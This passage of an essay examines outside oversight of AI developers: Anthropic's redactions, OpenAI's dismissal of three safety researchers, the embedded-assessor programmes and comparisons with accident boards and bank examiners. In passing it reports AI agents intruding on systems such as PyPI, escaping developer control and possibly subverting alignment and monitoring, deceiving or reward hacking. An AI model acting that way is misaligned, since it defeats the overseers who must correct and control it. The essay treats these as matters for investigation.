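Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help every developer go faster, including careless ones. The reason is weaker for evidence about an incident, because the record of a break-in reveals little about how to train a better model. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it published the whole transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI. However, the company still decides what counts as confidential, and it benefits from secrecy.

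The redactions soon led the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science to ask Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December because, it said, publication could help other developers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). Byrne accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but said it could still show the committee a copy in confidence, and asked for one by 11 December. That seems a reasonable answer to Anthropic's objection. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it has few practical ways to punish a foreign company that refuses.

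### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Balesni had helped run the insider-trading experiment at Apollo Research.

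The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

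Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it. Whichever account is right, other employees who are unsure whether a remark to METR is allowed will probably say less. California's new whistleblower protection does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

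A company can reduce this uncertainty by giving permission in advance, as Anthropic did when it allowed its staff to share confidential information about the four intrusions. The investigators then learn more, and employees who answer them honestly can point to written permission.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Such a delay is normal for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for evidence that a model deceives people, which the public may want to know about before the company has a fix.

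The first agreements came in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works on agreed topics and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

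Apollo Research has the broadest task of the outside investigators that have described their work in detail. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align or control them. They will study training, tests and the models that OpenAI's employees use, and check whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such attempts. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI on training against covert actions, so it knows the models well but may have to judge methods that it helped to test. It insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

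Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. This is worth checking because Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four assessors are credible. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI did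 not mention Altman's stronger promise.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Veto over the report | Redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Six days, seven questions, about 1,300 transcripts | None over a general account of scope and terms | Any other non-public information | No fee; about $400,000 in credits |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August–October | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, internal data | METR published its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that this had happened | No fee; free use of models |
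| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people with employee-like access | None | Some sensitive information | No fee, under METR's policy |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Agreed topics, for six weeks (Transluce) to four months (Apollo) | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Confidential information | No fee for METR, under its policy |

METR found in November that a company with no veto can still remove most of the useful evidence. That study began two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so the newer and apparently narrower redaction terms may not have applied to it. METR's next report from Anthropic should show whether the new terms make a difference.

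### Accident boards, bank examiners and compulsory access

In other industries, the company under investigation does not set these terms. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, leads the investigation whether or not the airline agrees. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts who help collect the facts, but the board's own staff analyse them and the board decides the probable cause. It can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Plaintiffs may not use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be evasive.

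The board also handles secrets differently. The law forbids the board to release a cockpit voice recording but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The board can also disclose a trade secret to protect public safety, after giving the company a chance to object. Similar rules could have let Anthropic argue for each of its redactions in November while someone else decided whether to allow them.

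Such a board would have a harder time discovering AI incidents than plane crashes. Wreckage is difficult to hide, but even Anthropic didn't know about the January intrusion for about seven months. The board would therefore need developers to report incidents, and under California's current definition they would have had to report few or none of this year's. It would also need money for computing. If the attorney general is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, investigating every case would take about $32 million in credits, assuming each cost as much as the Hugging Face inquiry. The board would have to choose the serious cases, as METR proposes, and settle for brief reports on the rest.

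Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work full time inside the largest American banks. These examiners can look for problems before anything fails, which an accident board usually cannot. METR's team is similar in having desks and access inside the company. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and regulators can order it to change its practices. For this reason, Gyges doubts that METR could check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank.

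Banking is also a poor model for informing the public, because examiners' reports are confidential by law. Examiners don't always act on what they see, either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June. An outsider working alongside them might have objected, but would have needed the authority to stop the run or direct access to someone who had it.

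Some regulators can already demand access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and require the provider to give them access. The Commission could in principle send researchers like METR's into a company to investigate questions it chooses. California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that a subpoena is less useful on its own, because officials have to know which records to request and how to interpret them.

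Compulsion could also make employees less helpful to investigators. Wijk and colleagues got a lot of help from OpenAI's staff, who explained the data and ran extra searches. Employees who expect a prosecution would probably answer more cautiously, on their lawyers' advice. The NTSB keeps its safety investigations separate from lawsuits to limit this problem, and an AI board would need to do something similar.

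It therefore seems sensible to use a public board for serious incidents and resident evaluators for routine checks, and to give both a legal right of access. The board could hire people from METR or Apollo, since few others have the skills. They would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence, but the company would no longer choose the dates or decide whether they could return. Companies would also find it harder to object that outsiders cannot keep secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A public body that held several companies' secrets would be a much more attractive target. It would need to keep the most sensitive records on the developers' own premises, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.
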